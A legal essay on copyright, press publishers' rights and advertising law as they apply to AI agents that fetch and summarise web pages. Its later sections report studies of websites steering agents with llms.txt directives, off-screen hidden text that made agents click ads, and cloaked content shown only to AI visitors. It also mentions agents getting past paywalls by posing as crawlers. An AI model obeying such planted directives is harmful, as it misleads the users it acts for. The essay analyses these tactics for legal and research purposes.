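Grimmelmann is somewhat uneasy about this development. Courts concluded, almost by accident, that copying so that people can read may infringe, while copying so that computers can read is exempt. He warns that this leads to a copyright system in which humans are "surprisingly peripheral". If a publisher can charge people who read a review but can do nothing about people who send an agent, the law gives people a reason to send agents instead of reading for themselves.

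The usual defense of machine reading is that it doesn't take readers away from the work. Google's index didn't replace reading the books, and nobody bought Accolade's games to enjoy Sega's code. That defense is weaker when an agent reads a printer review and passes on its advice, since most people read such reviews for the advice. On the other hand, copyright has never stopped a friend who has read the review from recommending a printer, though the friend probably paid for the magazine or borrowed it from a library that did.

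### What Brauneis means by expression

In *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (2024), the law professor Brauneis compares training AI models with how human authors learn. People learn from other people's work without reproducing it, but they still pay, directly or indirectly, for most of what they learn from. Libraries and second-hand sales reduce the cost, and advertising covers some of it. No general rule makes copying free because the purpose is to learn, and Brauneis doubts that there should be one for machines.

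He mainly criticizes the use of the word "expression", which he thinks scholars have used in three senses. One, which he calls constitutive expression, is what the work consists of, such as the reviewer's particular choice and arrangement of words. A model that processes the review word by word uses these words, so its use is expressive in this sense.

Actionable expression is protected material that reappears in a new work closely enough to infringe. AI models and human authors both rarely produce it. If copying were fair use whenever the output contained no actionable expression, people would be entitled to copy as freely as machines, and a student could photocopy a textbook as long as the resulting essay was original. Brauneis thinks this would expand fair use far too much.

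Felt expression is the reaction a work produces in a being capable of having one. People and machines differ here, because a person always has some response to a novel they read and a computer has none. Brauneis accepts this difference but argues that it should have no legal effect. Copyright protects works for what they teach as well as for how they entertain, and every work does some of both. Copying a work to train a model therefore doesn't have a wholly new purpose, even though the model feels nothing.

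Hardly anyone reads printer reviews for the emotional experience, so a copyright test based on feeling would give reviews, manuals and reference books very little protection against machine reading, even though their whole value is in teaching people things.

Defenders of non-expressive use can answer that the test is whether a person takes in the work, not whether anyone feels anything, since Japanese law, as the agency explains it, already counts intellectual satisfaction as enjoyment. With that test, the theory no longer undervalues dry writing. Brauneis's point about payment remains, because the agent's user still benefits from the review's educational value without paying for it. But people pay to obtain a work, not each time they learn something from it. His comparison therefore supports requiring an agent to access the review lawfully, for example through its user's subscription, more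 clearly than it supports a separate fee for machine reading.

Brauneis also rejects the argument that training is simply reading and so should be as free as reading. He argues that copyright's exclusive rights were designed around human limits. A person reads slowly, forgets most of it and can't quickly produce a thousand variations, so lawmakers could leave private reading free without much harm to authors. Training algorithms don't have those limits, and he thinks they should not benefit from a freedom that depended on them. He adds that computers can't react to works, remember their reactions or act on them.

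That last point is in tension with his treatment of felt expression. A machine's lack of feeling doesn't help it under fair use, yet it counts against the machine in a comparison with a human reader. The two positions may be consistent, because one concerns what a work is for and the other concerns why reading is free. A human reader who likes a reviewer may subscribe or buy the reviewer's book, while an agent won't become a fan. But an agent can report to a user who might, so this difference matters less when software reads for a particular person than when it reads to train a model.

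The argument from human limits is also weaker when the task is small. An agent that reads six reviews to buy one printer is doing roughly what a patient user would have done in an afternoon. But the provider's system might read the same review for a million users. Whether the reading exceeds human limits therefore depends on whether a court attributes it to the user or the provider, the same question that arose over who visited the website.

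### The human reader in American courtrooms

American judges have considered whether machine reading is like human reading in cases about training AI models. Their reasoning is relevant to an agent that consults a review, but the rulings don't decide what the agent may do, because it isn't training on the review.

Smit recounts that in Bartz v. Anthropic, decided on June 23, 2025, the authors' lawyers argued that using books to train the model Claude was like using books to teach a person to read and write, so authors should be able to forbid it. Judge William Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that people may have to pay to get hold of a text, but that charging them each time they read it, remember it or draw on it would be "unthinkable". He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about "training schoolchildren to write well". He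 ruled that the training was fair use, but that downloading millions of books from pirate libraries was not. Anthropic later settled the claims over those downloads for $1.5 billion.

Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria called the schoolchildren comparison an "inapt analogy". He said that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. Law professors supporting the authors had argued that a model learns from books just as people do, so training has the same purpose as ordinary reading and isn't transformative. Chhabria rejected that comparison too, because a model extracts statistical patterns by repeating a prediction exercise billions or trillions of times. He found that training was transformative, and Meta won because the authors had not proved harm to their market.

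Smit thinks Alsup was misled by a metaphor. On Smit's reading, Alsup reasons that AI training is free because learning is free and training is learning, but "training is learning" is only a figure of speech. This criticism goes a little too far. An analogy can support a legal conclusion if the two things are alike in the ways that matter. Smit concedes that Alsup may have meant this, but says the judge should then have explained it better. Bruni, in *Training on Trial*, objects more specifically that the comparison hides the fact that training involves copying, which human reading doesn't require.

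The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in Thomson Reuters v. Ross on September 29, 2026. Ross had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy. Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor, each pairing a legal question with relevant and irrelevant passages. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for Thomson Reuters's legal database Westlaw. The trial court found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes.

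Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case" and upheld the ruling against Ross, which had used Westlaw's headnotes for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete with Westlaw directly. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the court regarded the training as an intermediate step toward a rival service and found the use "minimally transformative at best". Ross's customers never saw the headnotes, but that wasn't enough to make the copying fair.

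Ross is an imperfect test of machine reading because memo writers did some of the copying, reading the headnotes and reworking them into questions before any software processed them. The case also differs from Sega, where copying was the only way to reach the unprotected material. The company already had about ten million free opinions, and its contractor could have written the questions from those. Authors Alliance, which supports authors who want their work to circulate widely, argued in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the ruling was a disservice to fair use and misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are few ways to express an idea.

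The Third Circuit pointed out that Ross's system was not generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in the pending AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately. As of November 5, 2026, American courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*).

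An agent that reads one review and buys a printer doesn't compete with the reviewer the way Ross competed with Westlaw. A provider that fetches reviews to offer its own buying advice comes closer to doing so, even if it never quotes them.

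## Fetching protected articles to answer a user's question

Ross trained its search engine on Westlaw's headnotes before any lawyer typed a question. An AI agent that consults a printer review fetches it after the user asks a question, then gives it to a model whose training has already ended. This is retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Publishers have a more immediate objection to retrieval than to training, because the answer can replace a visit to the article.

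### From the question to the answer

Suppose the user asks whether the $180 printer jams. Asking the question doesn't infringe copyright. The provider's software turns the question into a search and picks some pages to read. If it searches an existing index, the provider or search company that built the index may already have copied the review, and that copy needs its own legal justification.

The software then requests the review from the publisher's server. Copyright does not cover the request itself, but many legal systems separately prohibit breaking through technical protection such as a paywall. Whether the user or the provider made the request may depend on whose computer sent it, as it did in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity.

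When the page arrives, the receiving computer stores it. The reproduction right covers this copy unless it lasts too briefly to count or an exception applies, such as the EU's exception for temporary copies. If the copy is on the provider's server, the provider most likely counts as having made it. The software then splits the article into passages and puts the most relevant ones in the model's input with the question. This further copy can disappear as soon as the model finishes writing, unless the provider logs the model's inputs.

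Finally, the model writes an answer and the provider sends it to the user. If the answer repeats the reviewer's sentences, it is another copy of them, and sending it to many people may also infringe the right to make the work available to the public. An agent that buys the printer without reporting on the review skips this step.

Publishers can see the fetch in their server logs, and they can question a chatbot and read its answers, but they cannot see the copies made in between. Those copies are on the provider's machines, so a court would need the provider's records to know how long they lasted.

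### Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice is considering how European law applies to this sequence in Like Company v Google, its first case on generative AI. Like Company runs free, ad-funded Hungarian news sites. It claims that Google's chatbot, first called Bard and then Gemini, infringed its rights between June 2023 and May 2024.

*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's example. In July 2023 one of its sites reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked the chatbot to summarise the article. The answer described a pool 25 metres long and 5 metres deep and reported criticism of the plan, neither of which was in the article.

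Like Company relies on a right that Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive gives to press publishers established in the EU, rather than on copyright in its articles. The right lets publishers control whether online services can copy their publications or make them available for online use. It doesn't cover links, very short extracts, or private or non-commercial use by individuals, and it expires two years after the January 1 following publication. The directive's definition of a press publication includes special-interest magazines, so a recent printer review in a European computer magazine could qualify, but the right would have expired for a three-year-old review.

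Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges deliberate, delivered his opinion on November 3, 2026. According to *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), publishers object both to chatbots taking articles without permission or payment and to summaries that may replace the articles.

Article 15 applies only to an "online use", which Szpunar concludes includes retrieval but not training. The distinction makes sense because retrieval takes an article from a live website to answer a question someone is asking online, whereas training processes a stored collection of text long before anyone asks a question. In another case two weeks later, Szpunar said that the right does not apply when publishers themselves put their publications on an online service. But a service that reuses an article the publisher has already put online performs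 a separate act, which the publisher's right covers, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026).

Google argued that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone has implicitly agreed to their use by chatbots. Szpunar rejected this because the same Google bots collect pages for both Gemini and Google's search engine, so a publisher may allow them because blocking them could hurt its site's place in search results.

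### When the copies are free

Szpunar describes the copies that the software makes while producing an answer as "legally relevant or freely permitted", depending on the circumstances. The Court of Justice of the European Union's Spanish press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), identifies two factors: how the chatbot reached the article and what its answer reuses.

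A chatbot can infringe the publisher's right by accessing the article unlawfully, in particular by getting around an effective technical measure such as a paywall. It can also infringe if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. If the access was lawful and the answer only reports facts, the publisher has no claim. Szpunar reasons that the right protects the investment in producing a publication and does not give anyone a monopoly on the news.

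The access factor doesn't depend on a human reader. If an agent bypassed the paywall around the printer review and told the user only that this model jams less than its rivals, it would probably infringe under Szpunar's approach, though the same sentence drawn from a freely available review would be lawful.

The answer factor does depend on a reader, because it concerns whether the user still needs the article. Publishers may be disappointed that a one-line verdict is permitted even though it makes the review unnecessary for many buyers, because it reuses none of the reviewer's expression. The publisher has to show both that the answer replaces the article and that the article's expression is recognisable in it. As Rijo points out, rewording does not automatically protect a provider. A paraphrase can still infringe if it follows the article's way of telling the story closely enough.

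The right to make an article available has a higher threshold for infringement. As a rule, a chatbot infringes it only when the article's expression is systematically recognisable in answers to users' questions about it. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible when such uses are inherent in its business model, or when it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. The provider would then be responsible even if a user had asked for the retelling. In Szpunar's view, Google seems to have taken suitable measures.

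Like Company's dolphin example probably fails this test. The invented pool helps Google because an answer cannot reproduce something the article never contained. A publisher harmed by a false summary needs a different legal claim, and two of the newspapers suing in Tokyo have made such a claim.

Scholars disagreed about these questions before the opinion. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, which Google funded, argued that retrieval-based summaries that paraphrase within "very short extracts" fall outside Article 15. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argued that chatbot outputs, especially through public interfaces, may amount to communication to the public.

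### What the opinion leaves open

The Hungarian court also asked about training. Szpunar advised the judges not to answer, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He nevertheless said that the EU's exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works. The exception requires lawful access, so developers may not collect text from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites (Cornelißen 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). Szpunar called some of his views on these hypothetical matters provisional.

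The opinion does not bind the Court, which has not yet ruled. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation. Hong, who covered the hearing for Courthouse News, expected the judgment several months after the opinion. The Hungarian court will then have to apply the Court's answer to the dolphin article. Until the Court rules, a national judge can use Szpunar's reasoning as a proposal but should not cite it as law.

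Before Szpunar wrote, the European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had urged the judges to be careful. Its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warned that an ambiguous description of a fast-moving technology could deprive society of some of the benefits of AI. The group feared that a rash decision would push Europe towards an economy of licences, in which multinationals from outside Europe sell AI as a service, and would still not solve the problems of creators' consent and fair distribution of the money. Szpunar's test meets part of this concern, because facts from lawfully accessed articles need no licence, but it does not ensure that journalists receive a share of any licence fees.

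### Whether publishers can really refuse

Another objection is that the opinion's claims about the market are often unsourced. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition scholar Schrepel (2026) counted 34 points in the opinion that rely on claims about prices, traffic, licensing or bargaining, and found that 18 cite no source. None of the 34 cites a competition authority, although five authorities have examined dealings between Google and the press since 2020. Schrepel accepts that a claim isn't wrong just because it is unsourced, and regards several of the unsourced claims as standard.

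Schrepel mainly disputes Szpunar's conclusion that the proposed rule "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position". Szpunar reasons that chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news, so publishers who can withhold them can sell them. Schrepel replies that bargaining strength depends on what each side can do if there is no deal. A publisher that blocks Google's bots risks losing the search traffic that brings most of its readers, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another. Szpunar had recognised this risk to publishers when rejecting implied consent.

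This criticism is strongest against Google, which runs both the search engine and the chatbot. A publisher can block a provider that has no search engine without risking its search traffic. But it still matters how easily the provider can replace the publisher. Dozens of sites review printers, so a provider can easily do without one of them, but a newspaper that breaks a story nobody else has is harder to replace.

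Even if Schrepel is right about bargaining, it doesn't follow that the judges should widen the publishers' right. Szpunar uses the claim about bargaining to show that his rule is fair to both sides, and the test for infringement could survive without it. The remedy might instead be to regulate the negotiations. In his later opinion on the Belgian law, Szpunar accepted that a country may have an authority supervise talks between publishers and online services, and may make the services disclose the information needed to work out a payment, provided both sides remain free not to sign. The Court had already held in May 2026 that Italy's system for these negotiations may be compatible with EU law, subject to conditions (Rosati, 2026, *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law*).

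### The Tokyo lawsuits

Three Japanese newspapers are suing Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser, over the articles it fetches for its answers. The Yomiuri Shimbun filed first, in the Tokyo District Court on August 7, 2025. It alleges that Perplexity took 119,467 of its articles between February and June of that year. The newspaper got this figure by analysing its server logs, according to a report by the journalism site Nieman Lab reproduced by Currier (2025).

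The Yomiuri wants ¥16,500 for each article, a price based on its regular licensing fee, according to The Star's *Yomiuri sues US AI startup over use of articles* (2025). For 119,467 articles, that comes to about ¥1.97 billion. The Japan Times reports a total claim of ¥2.2 billion ($14.7 million), and the OECD's *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026) reports about ¥2.1 billion. The difference is probably lawyers' fees, for which claimants in Japan commonly add about 10 percent. That would bring the total to roughly ¥2.17 billion. The Yomiuri also wants compensation for lost advertising because, it argues, Perplexity's users read the summary and never visit the newspaper's site.

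Server logs are good evidence that Perplexity fetched the articles, but not of whether a particular article contributed to an answer or whether the answer repeated its wording. This could matter a great deal in Japan, where Article 30-4 can permit copying if nobody is meant to enjoy the work's expression. The Yomiuri also alleges that Perplexity sent users answers resembling its articles, and it will need evidence of the answers to prove that. The licensing price is also open to argument, since a customer licensing more than 100,000 articles might expect a discount.

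Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun jointly sued Perplexity on August 26, 2025, seeking ¥2.2 billion each. They allege that Perplexity has copied and stored their articles since at least June 2024 and continued despite their attempts to block it, according to MLex (2025). They also accuse it of putting their names on inaccurate summaries, in breach of Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act. That claim covers the kind of harm that a made-up detail, such as a dolphin pool, could cause, because it concerns the newspapers' reputation and does not require the answer to copy anything.

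Perplexity disputes the claims in both suits. Hogan Lovells' *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* lists the joint suit as ongoing, and the OECD's *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026) described such suits as ongoing in May 2026.

### The American lawsuits

The United States has no equivalent of Article 15, so American publishers have to prove infringement of copyright itself. Early US rulings on summaries make a distinction similar to Szpunar's.

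In Advance Local Media v. Cohere, 14 publishers, including Forbes, The Atlantic and the Guardian, sued Cohere, an AI company whose chatbot retrieved their articles. Cohere asked the federal trial court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim over summaries that did not repeat articles word for word. Judge Colleen McMahon refused in November 2025 because the publishers had plausibly alleged that the summaries followed the articles' expression too closely. Earlier that year, Judge Sidney Stein of the same court had dismissed a claim against OpenAI over bullet-point summaries of articles from the Center for Investigative Reporting, because the summaries differed too much from the articles in style and structure. Both judges ruled only on whether the complaints described an infringement, so neither decided whether retrieval is fair use.

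Perplexity faces several suits of its own. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, and the New York Post sued it in October 2024. In August 2025, a judge refused to dismiss that case or move it out of New York, again without deciding fair use. Encyclopaedia Britannica sued in September 2025, and The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued in December.

Another suit concerns the bargaining problem that Schrepel describes. Penske Media, the publisher of Rolling Stone, sued Google under antitrust law in September 2025, alleging that Google requires publishers to supply articles for its AI summaries if they want to appear in search results.

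### Robots.txt and paywalls

Many sites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers they want to stay away and the pages those crawlers should avoid. Software can ignore it. Under the 2022 internet standard for the file, its rules are not a form of access authorization.

Judge Stein considered the legal force of robots.txt in December 2025, in a suit against OpenAI by Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag. Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had broken the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) by ignoring robots.txt. The DMCA, a 1998 law, prohibits circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. Stein dismissed the claim, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which they can ignore without breaking a lock.

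Szpunar's requirement that a technical measure be "effective" suggests a similar answer in Europe. But his test covers measures against extracting articles as well as against reading them, so a system that detects and blocks bots might qualify. Robots.txt matters more for training, because publishers who want to opt out of the data-mining exception online must do so in a machine-readable way, and the file is one way to try.

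A further argument for an agent acting for one subscriber is that robots.txt isn't meant for it. In 2025 both Google and Perplexity stated in their technical documentation that tools which fetch a page at a user's request generally ignore the file. On this view the agent is closer to a browser than to a crawler. The copyright blog IPKat's *‘It doesn’t pay to make predictions’* similarly compares AI agents with the website readers in the Meltwater case, who needed no licence. The comparison works well for an agent that opens one review, but less well for one that opens 300 pages to choose a printer, because that puts a load on the sites that no single reader would.

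A paywall withholds the article until the reader logs in, so bypassing it is much easier to treat as circumvention. An agent that logs in with its user's own password doesn't bypass the paywall. In I.M.S. v. Berkshire, a federal court in New York held in 2004 that even using someone else's valid password without permission was not circumvention under the DMCA. Some later courts have disagreed, but an agent using its user's own password is easier to defend. An agent that gets in by posing as a search engine's crawler, which some paywalled sites admit, would be much harder to defend.

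The magazine's subscription terms may still forbid agents. It is unclear whether breaching those terms makes the access unlawful under Szpunar's test, because his main example is circumventing a technical barrier. A publisher that relies only on its terms would be safer suing for breach of contract.

### One subscriber or thousands

Suppose the user subscribes to the magazine that reviewed the printer. The agent logs in through the user's account, reads the review, tells the user that this model jams less than its rivals, and deletes the text. Under Szpunar's approach, the provider has a strong case because the access was lawful and the answer reports a fact. The magazine still receives its subscription fee and loses, at most, some advertising views.

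The case is harder if the user asks the agent to retell the whole review. The retelling makes the original unnecessary, which is Szpunar's test, but this reader has already paid for the original. A judge could reason that the subscription has rewarded the publisher's investment, or could apply the test as written. Since Article 15 doesn't cover private use by individuals, the magazine would have to pursue the provider and show either that such retellings are inherent in the provider's business or that the provider had done nothing credible to prevent them.

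Suppose the provider buys one subscription, fetches the review once, and uses the stored text to advise 10,000 people. The login is genuine, but the magazine sold access to only one reader. If the answers regularly reproduce the reviewer's expression, the provider probably infringes both the right to control copies and the right to make the review available. If each answer gives only the verdict, the magazine may be left with a claim over the stored copy and a claim for breach of the subscription terms, which is a weak position given that its review helped 10,000 buyers and earned it one subscription.

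Many agents will probably fall between these two cases, with hundreds of subscribers each using an agent from the same provider. If the software fetches the review for each subscriber, each fetch resembles the single subscriber's. If the provider reuses the first copy to save time, it may also use the review to answer people who never subscribed. A judge would need records showing which account fetched the text and which answers used it.

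The damages could also depend on those records. At the Yomiuri's price of ¥16,500, a provider that fetched one review 500 times would owe ¥8.25 million if the court counted every fetch, but only ¥16,500 if it counted each article once.

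## Whether an advertisement can mislead an agent

An agent may be authorized to read a page that contains false claims. Suppose the printer agent, before buying, finds a sponsored listing, which a seller has paid the shop to show near the top of the results. The listing is for the $180 printer and states that more than 10,000 customers have chosen it, when the real number is 300. The agent buys the printer, and the user sees only a receipt. Advertising law prohibits misleading people, so the seller might argue that it misled nobody because no person read the claim.

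### How the law decides that a message misleads

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) said it looks for a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. The message must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material. It does not need to show that the message actually deceived anyone.

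Some details of the statement matter more when software reads the advertisement. The FTC judges the overall impression, so accurate small print may not make up for a false headline. When a seller aims a message at a particular group, such as doctors or terminally ill people, the FTC judges it from the viewpoint of an ordinary member of that group. It also presumes that any interpretation the seller intended is reasonable. But a seller isn't liable for every odd misunderstanding. The statement quotes an older decision, in which the FTC explained that the name "Danish pastry" isn't deceptive just because a few people may believe all of it comes from Denmark.

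Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the assumed reader is an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed, reasonably observant and circumspect". The Court of Justice has accepted that cognitive biases can affect even this consumer. Under Article 6, a practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if it is likely to deceive the average consumer despite being factually correct. In both cases, it must also be likely to lead the consumer to make a purchase decision they would not otherwise have made.

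On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. According to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026), it would repeal the directive and re-enact its substance as a regulation that applies directly in every member state. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists AI agents acting on people's behalf among the problems the Act tackles, but *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) says protection in relation to AI agents still needs careful thought. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, so the directive remains the law.

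### A false claim that the agent passes on

In the easiest case, the agent tells the user that more than 10,000 customers have chosen this printer, and the user replies, "Buy it." The claim has misled a person, and neither the American nor the European test requires that person to have read it on the seller's own page. The seller put the claim where shopping software would collect it and had reason to expect the software to repeat it.

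The question is harder if the agent changes the claim. The listing might describe the ink plan truthfully, including the monthly charge, while the agent reports only that the printer "comes with free ink". The seller said nothing false, and the Danish pastry principle would protect it from one agent's unusual summary. But if most agents shorten the offer in the same way, the listing begins to resemble an advertisement whose headline misleads people despite accurate small print. A regulator could check by running several common agents on the page, much as it now uses consumer surveys to learn how people understand an advertisement.

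Otherwise the user's complaint is against the provider. On July 1, 2026, the FTC published a proposed policy on AI companies that manipulate their systems' behaviour contrary to what consumers reasonably expect. The proposal is not final, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that deliberate steering may be deceptive whatever the company's motive, but an inaccurate answer alone is not a violation. A clear and conspicuous disclosure can also change what users reasonably expect. Under this policy, a provider that takes a seller's money to leave out the monthly charge would risk a deception claim, but one whose model merely summarised badly probably would not.

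### A false claim that only the agent reads

If the agent buys without reporting anything to the user, a regulator can still act as before when the claim was on the shop's public page, because the tests concern what an imagined shopper would understand. The user would find it harder to sue, because many private lawsuits, such as those for fraud, require the buyer to have relied on the false statement, and this user never saw it.

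If the agent relied on a false advertisement that the user never saw, a court could attribute the agent's reliance to the user. A company can sue a supplier that lied to its purchasing clerk, even if the directors never heard the lie. An AI agent is not an employee, but the seller's lie still caused the purchase. Attributing a state of mind is normally harder to justify, but it seems easier here because it only stops a dishonest seller from benefiting from the buyer's use of software.

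The rules are harder still to apply to a claim that appears only in a data feed, since no shopper could have read it. On a literal reading, the seller has told consumers nothing, so it could lie in the feed while keeping its web page accurate.

The FTC's rule about targeted groups supports a better reading. A seller that writes a feed for shopping agents is targeting people who shop through agents, so the FTC could ask how the message is likely to affect an ordinary member of that group whose agent receives it. The test would still be about a person, but it would account for the agent's role. The user is still misled, despite having no false belief about the number of customers, because they wrongly believe that the agent chose on the basis of honest product information.

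European law may need less reinterpretation to cover agents. Article 6 covers false information that is likely to cause a consumer's purchase decision, even if it would not deceive the average consumer. It is still unclear whether a purchase through an agent is the consumer's decision, which is a question of attribution.

As a fallback, American law also lets the FTC act against unfair practices, regardless of what anyone understood. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss to many people can be substantial, and users can't avoid a false entry in a feed they never see.

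### Text that people cannot see

Some pages show software different content from what they show people. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often this happens. They fetched pages from 4,705 popular sites, identifying themselves as well-known AI agents in some requests and as an ordinary Chrome browser in others made at nearly the same time. They also fetched each page several times as Chrome to measure how much it changed on its own.

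The most common difference was refusal, with about one site in five turning away a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User. Altered pages were much rarer. Between 3 and 5 percent of sites served them to visitors using the names of AI systems, and almost as many served them to an unknown bot. Only four sites addressed AI systems in text that was missing from the version sent to a browser. On three of them the text was harmless, such as documentation for coding agents. On the fourth, a major news publisher gave every AI visitor text sponsored by a bank that it did not show to people or to Google's search crawler.

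Open steering was more common. About 70 sites used llms.txt, a file that websites publish for AI models, to tell models how to describe the site, which pages to prefer or which of its products to recommend. When Chen and colleagues tested such directives on six open-weight models, every model behaved as directed more often than it did without the directive. Warning the models that the text was untrusted did not remove the effect.

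Sellers can also influence agents without showing them a different page. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) analysed more than six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. After ChatGPT's release, the listings came to contain more information that AI models could use when selecting products, and the increase was over 40 percent of the maximum possible. A study with people found little or no change in the information useful to them. Some sellers may have adapted unintentionally, so this is weak evidence of manipulation, but it suggests that listings are already becoming better suited to software readers.

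Text hidden from people can get AI agents to click banner advertisements. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) built a copy of an Austrian news site and tested agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which worked mainly from the page's code. In ten runs per model, no agent clicked side banners that were plain linked images, even when the image included a picture of a button. A real button in the code drew clicks in seven runs each for GPT-4o and Claude and five for Gemini. Text placed off the screen, where sighted people never see it, drew clicks in all ten runs for GPT-4o and Gemini and nine for Claude. OpenAI's Operator, which works from screenshots, clicked none of the banners with pictured or real buttons.

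The hidden text in that experiment truthfully described the banner, so it was no more deceptive than the image descriptions that websites provide for blind people. If a seller hides a false statement there, the argument for deception is stronger than with a data feed, because the seller has added a lie for software to an honest public page. The seller can't easily claim that the statement was meant for human shoppers, who would have recognized it as false, and a judge could infer from the hiding place that the seller intended its effect.

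A hidden instruction, such as "recommend this printer over its rivals", fits the test less well because it is neither true nor false. The better argument is that it turns the agent's advice, which the user will probably take as independent, into an undisclosed advertisement. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* applies the ordinary deception test to advertisements that conceal what they are. The bank's copy is a subtler case because its code marked it as sponsored, so an advertiser could argue that it disclosed the sponsorship to its only reader. That defence should work only if ordinary agents take the marking into account or pass it on to the user.

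### What a "sponsored" label does to an agent's choice

A "sponsored" label protects shoppers by prompting them to weigh a message differently. Researchers can measure whether it has the same effect on software.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that displayed eight products from Amazon. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags, and asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy one for a typical person. All three models were less likely to choose a product tagged as sponsored. The tag lowered a 10 percent chance of selection to 8.9 percent with Claude, 8.0 with GPT-4.1 and 7.9 with Gemini. An "Overall Pick" tag, the shop's own endorsement, raised the same 10 percent chance to 24.3 percent with Claude, 19.9 with GPT-4.1 and 42.6 with Gemini. A tag warning of low stock had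 no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini slightly less likely to choose the product.

The label rightly makes agents less likely to choose a sponsored product, but the seller is usually paying for a better position, and all three models favoured the top row. Allouah and colleagues estimate that when a sponsored product moves from the bottom row to the top row of the same column, its chance of being chosen rises from 10 percent to about 25 percent with Claude and 20 percent with GPT-4.1, even after the penalty for the label. With Gemini it barely rises, to about 11 percent. Telling the models to ignore position had little effect. Position and tags still affected their choices when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain data list.

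People also favour products near the top of a page, so a labelled advertisement that is chosen for its position may be no worse for an agent's user than for anyone else. But people can learn to skip the first few results, while an agent's user doesn't know which position the agent's model favours. Even the model's maker might not know for long, since Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one when Google replaced the preview version with the official release.

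Newer models have since replaced all three, and *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) suggests that the details vary too much to carry over. The researchers had models choose between two closely matched products, either headphones or coffee machines. They added one sentence to one product's description and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase shows how much the sentence is worth to the seller. The 113,472 trials covered seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B.

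When GPT-4o chose between headphones, calling a product a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9 percent of the price, and a recommendation by audio experts was worth 19.8 percent. "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6 percent. Saying that nine out of ten buyers keep the product was worth 22.3 percent when the rival's description said that one in ten returns it, although the two statements mean the same thing. For Claude Sonnet, the best-seller claim was worth only 1.8 percent. Buecheler and colleagues caution that the percentages shift with the wording of the task and rest on six product pairs in each category.

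These figures are relevant to whether a false claim is material. If the same percentages held for printers, the false claim about 10,000 customers would be worth about $23 on the $180 model to a seller dealing with GPT-4o and about $3 to one dealing with Claude Sonnet. A seller could argue that the claim was immaterial to the agent that made the purchase. That argument should not help against the FTC, which presumes that express claims are material, but it might help in a private lawsuit over one purchase.

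### When the seller pays the provider

The shop's label tells the agent who paid the shop. It reveals nothing about anyone who paid the provider.

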